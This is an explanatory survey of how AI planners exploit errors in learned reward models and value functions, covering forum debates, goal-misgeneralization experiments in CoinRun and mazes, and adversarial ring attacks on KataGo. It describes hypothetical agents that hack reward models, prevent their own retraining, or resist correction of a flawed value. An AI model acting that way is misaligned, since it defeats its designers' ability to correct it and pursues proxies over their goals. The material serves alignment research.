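A planner that only searches for high-scoring plans can do as much damage as one that tries to deceive its evaluator, if the highest-scoring plans are bad. AI safety researchers disagree about how likely this is in a capable agent and whether a different design would avoid it. They have argued mostly on internet forums, using thought experiments instead of measurements. They seldom specify which kind of prediction error they mean, although several of their disagreements depend on it.

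### Reward model hacking

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, makes the generous assumption that the designers have a perfect reward signal, but using it takes a lot of time or money, for instance because a person has to judge each outcome. They therefore train a reward model on a sample of its outputs and keep training it alongside the agent. The agent has no hidden goal and tries to do what the reward model scores highly. It can plan, so it can find a promising sequence of actions that it has never tried.

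The reward model may still misjudge outcomes that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike its training data. Jenner compares this with a technique for studying image classifiers, in which researchers adjust an image until the classifier rates it as dog-like as possible. The result is not a picture of a dog. There are vastly more strange images than pictures of dogs, and an arbitrary function that fits the training data will probably rate some strange image above every picture of a dog. Trained networks generalise better than arbitrary functions, but high average accuracy isn't enough, because the outcome with the highest score has to be a good one.

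How often a planner finds a strange plan that outscores the best ordinary one depends heavily on how it searches, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the scores of strange plans are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the best ordinary plan scores five standard deviations above their mean. Each strange plan then has about a one in 3.5 million chance of scoring higher, so about three in ten million would. A planner that scored 128 strange plans at random would find one in only about one of every 27,000 decisions. But if scores vary smoothly, a planner that can calculate which changes raise a plan's score may find one much sooner. In Jenner's extreme example, the agent obtains the reward model's weights, computes which states would score highest, and works out how to reach them. He doubts that an agent would follow this exact plan and uses it only to show how hard an agent might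 optimize for the model's score.

The usual answer is to retrain the reward model on people's judgments whenever the agent does something new. Enough rounds of this might make the reward model accurate, in which case starting with a more robust one would only reduce the number of rounds needed. Jenner worries that the agent will find a plan in its world model that does irreparable harm the first time it is carried out. For example, a spray could turn every fruit in an orchard red and kill the trees. A reward model that counts red fruit would score this plan very highly, and the company would correct it only after the trees were dead. The agent might also foresee the retraining and prevent it, because a retrained agent would score worse under the current reward model.

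If the first mistake is survivable, retraining should correct a coherent proxy more effectively than noise. When robot A brings back ten unripe fruit, labeling them correctly reveals an error that affects every red unripe fruit in the orchard. Correcting a scattered error on one route does little to correct the predictor's errors on other routes. This advantage depends on Jenner's assumption that the labels are right.

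Jenner's best guess is that the problem is serious and needs a deliberate solution, but he would not be shocked if it turned out to be harmless. Reward models may become robust enough as they grow more capable, or the outcomes they score highest may be close to good ones. The artificial dog image looks more like a Dalmatian than random static does, which suggests that the classifier's errors are not pure noise and that the search partly exaggerates real features of dogs.

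One respondent accepts the danger but disputes how Jenner classifies it. Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing a training signal that expresses the designers' goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that goal. Jenner presents his case as one with no inner alignment failure in the agent. The respondent argues that the reward model has failed at inner alignment, because it received correct labels but learned something else, and that the agent and reward model have failed in the same way if treated as one system. The respondent adds that people use both terms differently. This failure fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, but only when the reward model has learned a concept such as redness.

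*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, examines the same weakness across many alignment proposals that use a helper model to align a main system. In Jenner's case, the helper is the reward model. The paper gives subjective ratings of how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helper, and finds a high risk in many proposals and some risk in all of them. It argues that a vulnerable helper is more worrying than an aligned main system that outsiders could exploit, because the helper's flaws can affect the main system's alignment.

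### Pursuing a grade and pursuing a goal

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks the design itself causes the problem. In his example, designers who want diamonds build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they train an actor to propose plans that get high grades. If the training succeeds, the actor's goal is a high grade. A plan that fools the grader serves this goal at least as well as a plan that makes diamonds, so the actor has an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner calls this *grader optimization*.

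The argument doesn't require the actor to tamper with any physical device. The grade could be the answer to a hypothetical question, such as how highly Einstein would rate the plan after long thought. The actor would then have a reason to look for plans that would mislead him.

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother whose son is neglecting his schoolwork. She could make him care about whether she would judge him to be working hard, or about working hard itself. Finding behaviour that would mislead her helps him only in the first case. In the second case, if he expects his friends' talk about a video game to distract him in class, he walks away because he wants to pay attention. He still compares plans and picks the one that seems best, but he isn't aiming for a high rating.

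Turner's personal estimate is about 95% that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He accepts that some cases are safe. An actor with very few possible actions has little room to exploit anything, and a grader that approves only a short list of plans written in advance can't be fooled. The danger arises when designers want good plans they could not have specified themselves.

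In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner tells a story he finds plausible about how relatively simple training techniques could produce an agent that values diamonds. The agent succeeds if it acquires and produces a lot of diamonds instead of pursuing some unrelated proxy, even if it doesn't maximise their number. Turner argues elsewhere that such a value need not be right about every conceivable plan, because no part of the agent is trying to find plans that the value gets wrong. For example, a fondness for sweets leads people to plenty of sweets even though it would misjudge some objects.

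Such an agent can still make mistakes. One correspondent suggested that the hardworking boy might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration, and die. Turner agreed this could happen but pointed out that the boy would not have been looking for a plan that fooled him. Turner also accepted that one of an agent's values could mislead another. For example, an agent's wish for luxury might lead it to see buying a golden laptop as a way to stimulate the economy, so that its wish to help others would also support the purchase.

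### When the value itself is wrong

The main objection to Turner's alternative is that designers can instil the wrong value. A trainer might mistake photographs of diamonds for real ones and reward an agent for them, and the agent might learn to value photographs. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent stones, a value that fits every correct reward just as well, and later produce huge quantities of quartz. The first agent learned from biased labels and the second from ambiguous ones, but neither is trying to fool anybody. Likewise, the mother might end up with a son who values difficult work for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

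Turner replied that a grader design has these problems too, because the designers must specify the grader correctly and train the actor to follow it. Even if they manage both, they get an actor that wants high grades. The critic answered that the size of the gaps matters more than their number. He added that with a grader, the designers need not settle every question beforehand. A person who is unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better can give the highest grade to a plan that helps him decide, whereas an agent that already wants diamonds has no such reason to wait.

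Even if a sensible agent considers only two or three plans, all of them may be bad, because they come from learned habits of thought that may favour the wrong thing. Other critics pointed out that broad search is useful, so somebody will probably build agents that do it. Turner thinks the incentives instead favour agents that don't search every possible plan, since an agent that does must spend effort protecting its evaluations from its own search.

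Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, objected that Turner was arguing only against simple graders that never change. A learned value function is also a grader, and it can be complicated. It might compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average the results, in which case a few wrong patterns would do little harm. Byrnes also thought that both designs face the same problem, and that Turner's seems free of conflict only because its description leaves out the person who wants the diamonds. That person has his own concept of diamonds, while one agent pursues the grader's concept and Turner's agent pursues its own. Either concept can differ from the person's, so either agent may choose a plan that he regards as a loophole.

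After talking further with Byrnes, Turner concluded that his own unclear writing had made them seem to disagree, and he narrowed his definition. An agent now counts as a grader optimizer only if the grade is the main or only thing it tries to increase. Someone who thinks of five outings with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but he is not a grader optimizer. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. The narrower definition clarifies what Turner opposes, but it doesn't address Byrnes's point about mismatched concepts.

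Turner's distinction matters for the orchard robot with predictor B, but not for robot A. Suppose predictor B overrates one route in 10,000 by twenty fruit. A robot that scores 100,000 routes will almost certainly find such a route and choose it. A robot that considers only three routes, which it thought of for other reasons, has about a 0.03% chance of including one. Robot A will drive to the unripe tree whether it seeks high grades from a grader that counts red fruit or values red fruit itself.

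### The search for an adversary

A related forum dispute began when someone asked whether a powerful AI system's safety properties need to be *adversarially robust*, meaning that they hold even under deliberate attack. A public chatbot clearly needs this because some of its users attack it, but the questioner could not see who would attack a system with good goals. If the system itself wanted to break its safety properties, its designers would already have made a serious mistake.

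One participant answered that the planner is the attacker. A value function that is accurate in ordinary situations may give huge values to a few strange ones. A tree search looks for the highest value it can reach, so in effect it looks for those situations.

His opponent saw the planner as a tool that the rest of the agent uses. A *reflective* agent, which can reason about its own thinking, also chooses how to plan. Someone who knows he is easily persuaded would not hire an expert to write the most convincing proposal possible. An agent that knew its value function was unreliable on strange plans would also have reason not to search through them.

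The two participants tested their positions on lookalike diamonds, which the agent's value function can't distinguish from real ones and which are much easier to make in large quantities. The first expected a capable agent to discover this easy source of value and use it. The second thought the agent would have no reason to, arguing that its training had rewarded it for getting real diamonds, so it would know how to find or make those. Lookalikes require a different process, which, on this view, the agent would not discover by studying geology or visiting jewellers. Each real diamond it obtained would also reinforce the habits that led to it.

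The first participant was not persuaded and replied that people who value saving lives sometimes consider uploading minds into a computer simulation, although nothing in human evolution rewarded anything like that. If an agent's habits block 995 out of 1,000 ways to discover lookalikes, a good planner may still find one of the other five. In the debate over Turner's proposal, a critic similarly argued that people can reason their way into destructive ideologies even though each person considers few ideas. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to think as much as that society does, which would give it as many opportunities to go wrong.

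The two participants did agree about some designs. The second accepted that an agent which runs a tree search and takes the action with the highest predicted value is optimizing its value function. By that standard MuZero is such an agent, so his defence does not apply to it. They also agreed about an agent that samples a possible future h, including its own action, with probability

$$P(h)=\frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'}e^{U(h')/T}}$$

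where U(h) is the value the agent assigns to that future and T controls how strongly it prefers higher values. As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the best-scoring future. Both participants thought that U would have to be adversarially robust in this design.

A larger T gives only limited protection. Suppose ten million accurately scored futures have the same score, and one bad future scores higher because of an error. If the gap is 10T, the bad future is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as any single one of the others, and the agent picks it about 0.2% of the time. If the gap is 20T, the agent picks it about 98% of the time.

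### Choosing among familiar plans

The second participant proposed a safer search, in which the agent draws candidate plans from a generative model trained on plans that worked well before. He compared it with sampling 10,000 images from a generative model of faces and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest. The classifier may be easy to fool with an arbitrary image, but the generative model rarely produces images that would fool it, so the five chosen images should still be faces. The first participant expected the same result, though neither reported trying it.

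Sampling plans from a generative model becomes less safe as the number of samples grows. If the model produces a plan that fools the evaluator with probability 2⁻ⁿ, it takes about 2ⁿ samples to find one. Drawing 10,000 samples corresponds to about 13 bits of selection, because 2¹³ is roughly 8,000. With n = 20, the chance that those samples include a fooling plan is about 1%. Over 100 decisions, each with 10,000 new samples, the chance of drawing at least one rises to 61%. Nobody in the thread knew what n would be for a realistic agent.

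The calculation assumes that plans fool the evaluator only by rare accident, which is reasonable for noise. Plans that exploit a coherent proxy can be much easier to find. A generative model trained on robot A's successful harvests would propose routes to trees full of red fruit, which in the new orchard include the unripe tree. Even if it proposed that tree only 5% of the time, n would be only about 4.3. Restricting the search to familiar plans removes strange ones, but it keeps the route to the unripe tree, which looks to robot A like an especially good familiar plan.

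The thread also considered an actor network that learns from a critic and no longer consults it when choosing actions. The second participant argued that such an actor learns only from states it visits in training, so a huge value somewhere else could not influence it. The first participant responded by imagining a critic that overvalues blue diamonds. The actor would learn to favour blue ones, and if it later came across a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting diamonds. Both may be right, because they are describing different errors. A scattered error in a state that the actor never visits gives it no training signal, but a general preference for blue can form on ordinary diamonds and carry over to painted ones. (DreamerV3's actor trains on trajectories that its world model generates, so it may meet errors in states that the real agent never reached.)

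### What a reflective agent can notice

A reflective agent needs some evidence that a score is wrong to avoid choosing a plan because of an erroneously high score. When the error is noise, it can often get that evidence. If predictor B gives a route a score of 25 and no route has ever yielded more than nine ripe fruit, the planner has good reason to doubt the score. It can also score a slightly different route past the same trees. The real harvest would barely change, but B's error is independent for each route, so the extra twenty fruit would almost certainly disappear from the score. A planner that accounts for the optimizer's curse can also discount high scores in general, or search less when it has evidence that its predictor is unreliable.

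Robot A's predictor would pass these checks. A score of ten is only slightly higher than nine, and other routes to the same tree also score ten. When the robot arrives, it finds ten red fruit, as predicted. The predictor is wrong by the company's standard, but the robot has nothing to correct because the prediction was accurate by the standard it uses.

One of Turner's critics raised a case that seems to lie in between. An agent that makes diamonds finds a more efficient process that leaves some impurities, and it may then have to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent would be careful, because it would foresee that a series of small concessions could end in stones it now considers worthless. It might commit itself to a limit before changing the process. This care protects whatever concept the agent already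 has. If it already counts quartz as diamond, it will be just as careful to keep making quartz, and it may resist the retraining that would correct it.

People sometimes revise their standards. One participant described looking for patterns in his own and other people's mistakes, and working through dilemmas in which his evaluations conflict. Both methods compare one standard with another. An orchard robot could do the same if it also measured sugar content, or if it treated redness only as evidence of what the company wants and asked when unsure. Robot A has only its count of red fruit, and by that count its harvest from the unripe tree was its best ever.

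## Experiments with game-playing agents

Games let researchers measure some of what people in the forum debates could only imagine. A game's rules define what an agent should achieve, and researchers can build situations that never came up in training. Most of the video game experiments used agents that learned to act directly, without planning, whereas Go programs plan and use a learned value function to compare moves.

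### CoinRun, the mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. Each agent normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few of them. It saw only the screen pixels. The training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic alongside the actor, which chooses the actions.

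In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random reachable places. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, but missed it less often than if the coin had been invisible, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

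Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere.

Such rare levels do not always help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing in the other levels. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, it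 may stop at this one when α ≤ ε. If a fraction β of the levels are distinguishing after training, the same agent can lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, it would lose at most 1% of the maximum reward in training but could lose over 90% afterwards. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2% of such levels was apparently enough for the difference between the proxy and the intended goal to affect training.

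Langosco and colleagues found a more persistent proxy in a maze game. A mouse learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places inside a region around that corner. Agents did better when the region was larger, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that when the region is small, heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so relying on the proxy only slightly reduces its performance.

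In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location did not predict reward. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way. This counts as a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, since the training reward was equally consistent with seeking yellow objects.

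In the game of keys and chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it got stuck for the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen. It may have learned to seek keys because it encountered them more often than it was rewarded for opening a chest.

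In all these games, the researchers inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour, which other goals might also explain. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end instead of simply moving right. To find out, the researchers examined its actor and critic separately.

### What the CoinRun critic valued

The critic takes a picture of the game and returns a number, so researchers can compare its output on pictures that differ in one respect. Langosco and colleagues used 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. At every stage, the coin made no significant difference. They also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. (Such maps are hard to interpret, and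 these leave open that the coin mattered a little.)

They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, but the actor had learned to move right. If the actor had been trying to reach the states that the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

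Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. The two networks had the same visual layers, so both had the same visual information. The disagreement plausibly arose because they were trained for different tasks. In almost every training situation the best action was some way of moving right, so the actor could do well without tracking the distance to the end. The critic had to predict higher values closer to the coin, so it needed a cue for closeness, and the wall was a reliable one. The wall was always solid in training, so neither network had training data from beyond it.

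This matters for planners because they would use the critic to choose actions. The CoinRun agents did not plan, so what follows is inference. A planner that searched over action sequences in CoinRun and scored the end of each with this critic would head for the end of the level, much as the actor did, and pass coins on the way. In a level with a permeable wall, it would stop at the wall, unlike the actor, because going through would lower its score. It would stay there while the critic kept predicting a reward that never came. Scoring more sequences would get it to the wall more reliably.

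A planner that also had a reward model might do better. If a coin lay within its planning horizon and the reward model recognised coins, a plan to collect it would score about 10, close to the most that any plan could earn, so the planner would usually take it. But a coin beyond the horizon would affect the score only through the critic, which ignored coins. The reward model could also share the critic's flaw, since it would have learned from levels in which every reward came at the wall.

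The critic's preference for the wall is the clearest measured case of a coherent proxy concept in a value function. However, the results are averages over 950 images, which show a common pattern but would hide any scattered errors. A planner would also simulate states that the actor never visited, and nobody measured the critic's values in those states.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. Repairing an agent's critic would therefore correct a planner that uses the critic, but might not change the actor.

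### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues saw the preference for the yellow gem in several training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out where it came from (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They first noticed a flaw in the original set-up, where shrinking the picture for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours and used a small 5 × 5 maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes.

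The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. In 1,000 test mazes, most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Nearly all remained competent, so a test of skill would not have revealed this difference.

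Part of the reason was how a computer represents colour. The agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green image, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red image hardly sees a green line, so only the gem attracts it. An agent that relies on the green image can see both objects and may choose between them by shape. The apparent preference for a colour or a shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice between two images. An agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

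Rare exceptions appeared in a larger batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An engineer who trained ten such agents would probably not see this behaviour, but could not rule it out in another agent trained the same way.

Whether separately trained predictors share a proxy can depend on the test as well as the training. In the test with the red line, most of the separately trained agents made the same choice, so comparing them would have revealed little. In the test with the green line they disagreed, which would have shown an engineer that the training had left the goal ambiguous.

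Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how orderly such preferences are. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then made each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. To test for order, they gave every object a score s and assumed that

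$$P(\text{agent reaches A before B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

An agent that gave each object a fixed, random score would also have orderly preferences, so the better evidence for a concept is that the scores followed features of the objects. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared their training goal's shape more than those that shared its colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with gems and lines, so it is not safe to generalise that networks prefer colour. Agents also continued to pursue features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature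 much less than it otherwise would.

### KataGo's cyclic groups

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person, uses a tree search to examine possible continuations. One part of its neural network suggests moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from each position. Each *visit* adds a position to the search tree, and the number of visits per move is the search budget.

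In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used the network to predict KataGo's replies when planning. The adversary's own network started with random weights and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo that used more and more search.

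The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary. This one exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99%, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

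The adversary won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games against the original program using 4,096 visits per move, a setting well above human level. The adversary was not good at Go, since human amateurs could beat it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

More search reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, a setting that would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The weakness may persist partly because KataGo's search uses KataGo's own network to predict the opponent's moves. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, the search will spend little time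 on the moves that capture it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new adversaries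 against each defended program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI, where several of the researchers worked.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same | new ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| the same | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
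| May 2024, trained on more positions | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| after nine rounds | ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| after nine rounds | ring found by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| the same | the same | 4,096 | 4% |
| vision transformer | adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences increased the computing power needed for attacks, and the 4% in the table shows that search can defeat some attacks. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every program, usually with a small fraction of the computing power used to train that program. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier adversaries but still lost to the last one. Almost all the reliable attacks used rings. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

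The transformer's failure rules out an explanation suggested by KataGo's developer, that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that breaks down on large groups. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains by playing itself, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. Architecture may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers resists the original ring attack better than a purely convolutional one.

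According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, developers continued to fix particular blind spots through 2025. In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers. No published test seems to show how these newer networks perform against cyclic attacks.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels mostly solved the problem, whereas in Go even playing 18% of games against an adversary did not. The random coins appeared all over the level, but each Go adversary kept repeating the one kind of ring that worked. The variety of the corrective examples may therefore matter more than their number.

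### Noise or a concept?

It is reasonable to call the ring weakness exploitable noise. People had used KataGo since 2019, but no one reported the weakness until an optimizer aimed at KataGo's errors found it. KataGo was also still playing to win, and no unintended goal explained its blunders. Related programs make similar errors in positions they rarely visit. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examined AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, in a game small enough to check every position. AlphaZero played optimally, but its value function was badly wrong about many positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never encountered. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an opponent that led a Go-playing AlphaZero into a position its network misjudged, and compares this error to classifiers labeling strange images as dogs.

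But this error is more consistent than scattered errors should be. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. People have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The original adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program, so the error is partly shared between separately trained networks.

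The effect of search supports the same conclusion. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) argues that tree search tolerates noisy values because it averages many of them, so errors that are as often positive as negative cancel out. If a search averages 1,000 values with independent errors, the typical error falls to about 3% of its original size. But if nearly all of those positions contain a threatened ring of stones that the network overrates every time, averaging barely reduces the error. This would explain why KataGo remains confident after searching so many positions.

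The weakness in undefended KataGo therefore looks more like a coherent error than noise. It depends on a feature that people can describe and use to predict when KataGo will blunder. It is still narrower than the CoinRun critic's preference for walls, because KataGo does not steer towards rings unless an opponent leads it there.

It is less clear whether the errors that remained after the defences share a pattern. People find the various rings similar and equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to defend against one kind often failed against another. KataGo's developer has pointed out that there are an enormous number of kinds of cyclic fight, and that an adversary that has found one that works has little reason to look for another. Training may have split one broad error into many small ones with no identifiable pattern.

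The Go case also differs from the earlier arguments about planners because a separate adversary searched for the errors. The adversary had its own goal, which makes this adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense. The results show that a very strong value function can contain large, exploitable errors, but they do not show how often a planner would run into such errors by itself. Nobody noticed the problem with rings for years, which suggests that KataGo seldom did.

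### Agents that plan at run time

No one seems to have published a repeat of the CoinRun experiment using an agent that plans while it acts and consults a learned value function. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) comes close, studying a network that learned to plan internally while solving a box-pushing puzzle. Goal misgeneralization is one motivation for the study, but it investigates how the network represents its plan and does not give the network a misleading goal.

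*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose target states and plan how to reach them. The thesis set out to reduce agents' false beliefs about which targets they can reach. It connects this work to goal misgeneralization, arguing that a separate estimator, which can reject bad targets, should reduce the problem.

*AnyGoal* (2026) tests planners under changed goals. In one case, a world model trained on pushing a T-shaped block performed poorly when the task was to avoid the block, though this required only familiar movements. The researchers changed the goal deliberately, and the difficulty was in predicting what would happen. A direct test would be to train a planner such as MuZero on CoinRun with the coin always at the wall, then move the coin and vary the search budget and planning horizon.

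## Experiments with planners that search a learned world model

A planner with no opponent like Wang and colleagues' Go adversary runs into its predictors' errors only if its own search leads to them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) and *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by executing the plans and comparing the results with the predictions. Both papers examined planners that search a *world model*, a dynamics model that predicts future observations or a compressed version of them.

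### Planning towards a goal image

The planners in both studies receive a picture of the desired outcome instead of a reward. An encoder network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features. A second network predicts the features that would follow from a sequence of actions. The cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal. Jia and colleagues use

$$c(a)=\big\|\hat z^{\text{vis}}_H-z^{\text{vis}}_g\big\|^2+0.1\,\big\|\hat z^{\text{pos}}_H-z^{\text{pos}}_g\big\|^2$$

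where ẑ_H is the predicted outcome of plan a after its last step and z_g represents the goal. The first term compares visual features, and the second compares the agent's own position. A lower cost is better.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) searches for the plan with the lowest cost. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, it draws 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and refits the distribution to them. After 30 iterations, it returns the distribution's mean as its plan. It scores 9,000 sequences in total, but each iteration after the first samples near the best sequences from the previous one. The studies also mention MPPI (model predictive path integral control), the planner in TD-MPC2, which instead gives more weight to candidates with better scores.

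This cost is a fixed formula, not a learned one, so the errors lie mainly in the predicted outcomes rather than in a separate *reward head*, the part of a network that outputs a reward. Selection still has the same effect. Whichever network causes the error, the planner favours plans whose predicted cost is below their true cost, the cost of the outcome they actually produce. But these experiments provide little evidence about unintended concepts, because the planner has no learned concept of a good outcome.

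### Scoring states that only a flawed model produces

In an agent that does have a reward model, errors in dynamics and errors in reward are hard to separate. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, showed why with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point per shot and earns 10 points for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting its centre. The explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit occurred.

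One of Talvitie's dynamics models predicted each pixel from a patch of neighbouring pixels that was too small to contain all the relevant information, so it produced malformed explosions that never occur in the real game. No amount of recorded play can determine their reward, because a reward function could assign them any value and still be exactly right about every real state.

Talvitie tested a "perfect" reward function that checked for the correct explosions. The planner evaluated each action by simulating 50 random continuations of 20 steps. With the flawed dynamics model, the planner performed badly because the reward function consistently failed to detect hits. This is the reverse of exploitation, since hits appeared to earn nothing while each shot still lost a point.

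His remedy was to run the same actions in the model and in the real game side by side, and to train the reward model to predict the real reward from the model's state. This reduces what he calls the hallucinated reward error,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,E\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big]$$

where s_t is the real state at step t and z_t is the model's version of it. Talvitie proved that this quantity limits the error in the values the planner computes, provided that the game is deterministic and the continuations ignore the current state. When he also trained the dynamics model on its own output, the planner did about as well as with a perfect model, even though the explosions were still malformed.

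In a related approach, agents such as TD-MPC2 and MuZero train their reward and value networks on states that the dynamics model predicts, so the networks learn to compensate for its errors (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026, *EfficientTDMPC*). Testing such a reward network only on real states would reveal little about the scores the planner uses. The networks also learn to compensate from action sequences the agent has executed, while the planner scores many that the agent has not.

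### More search, worse plans

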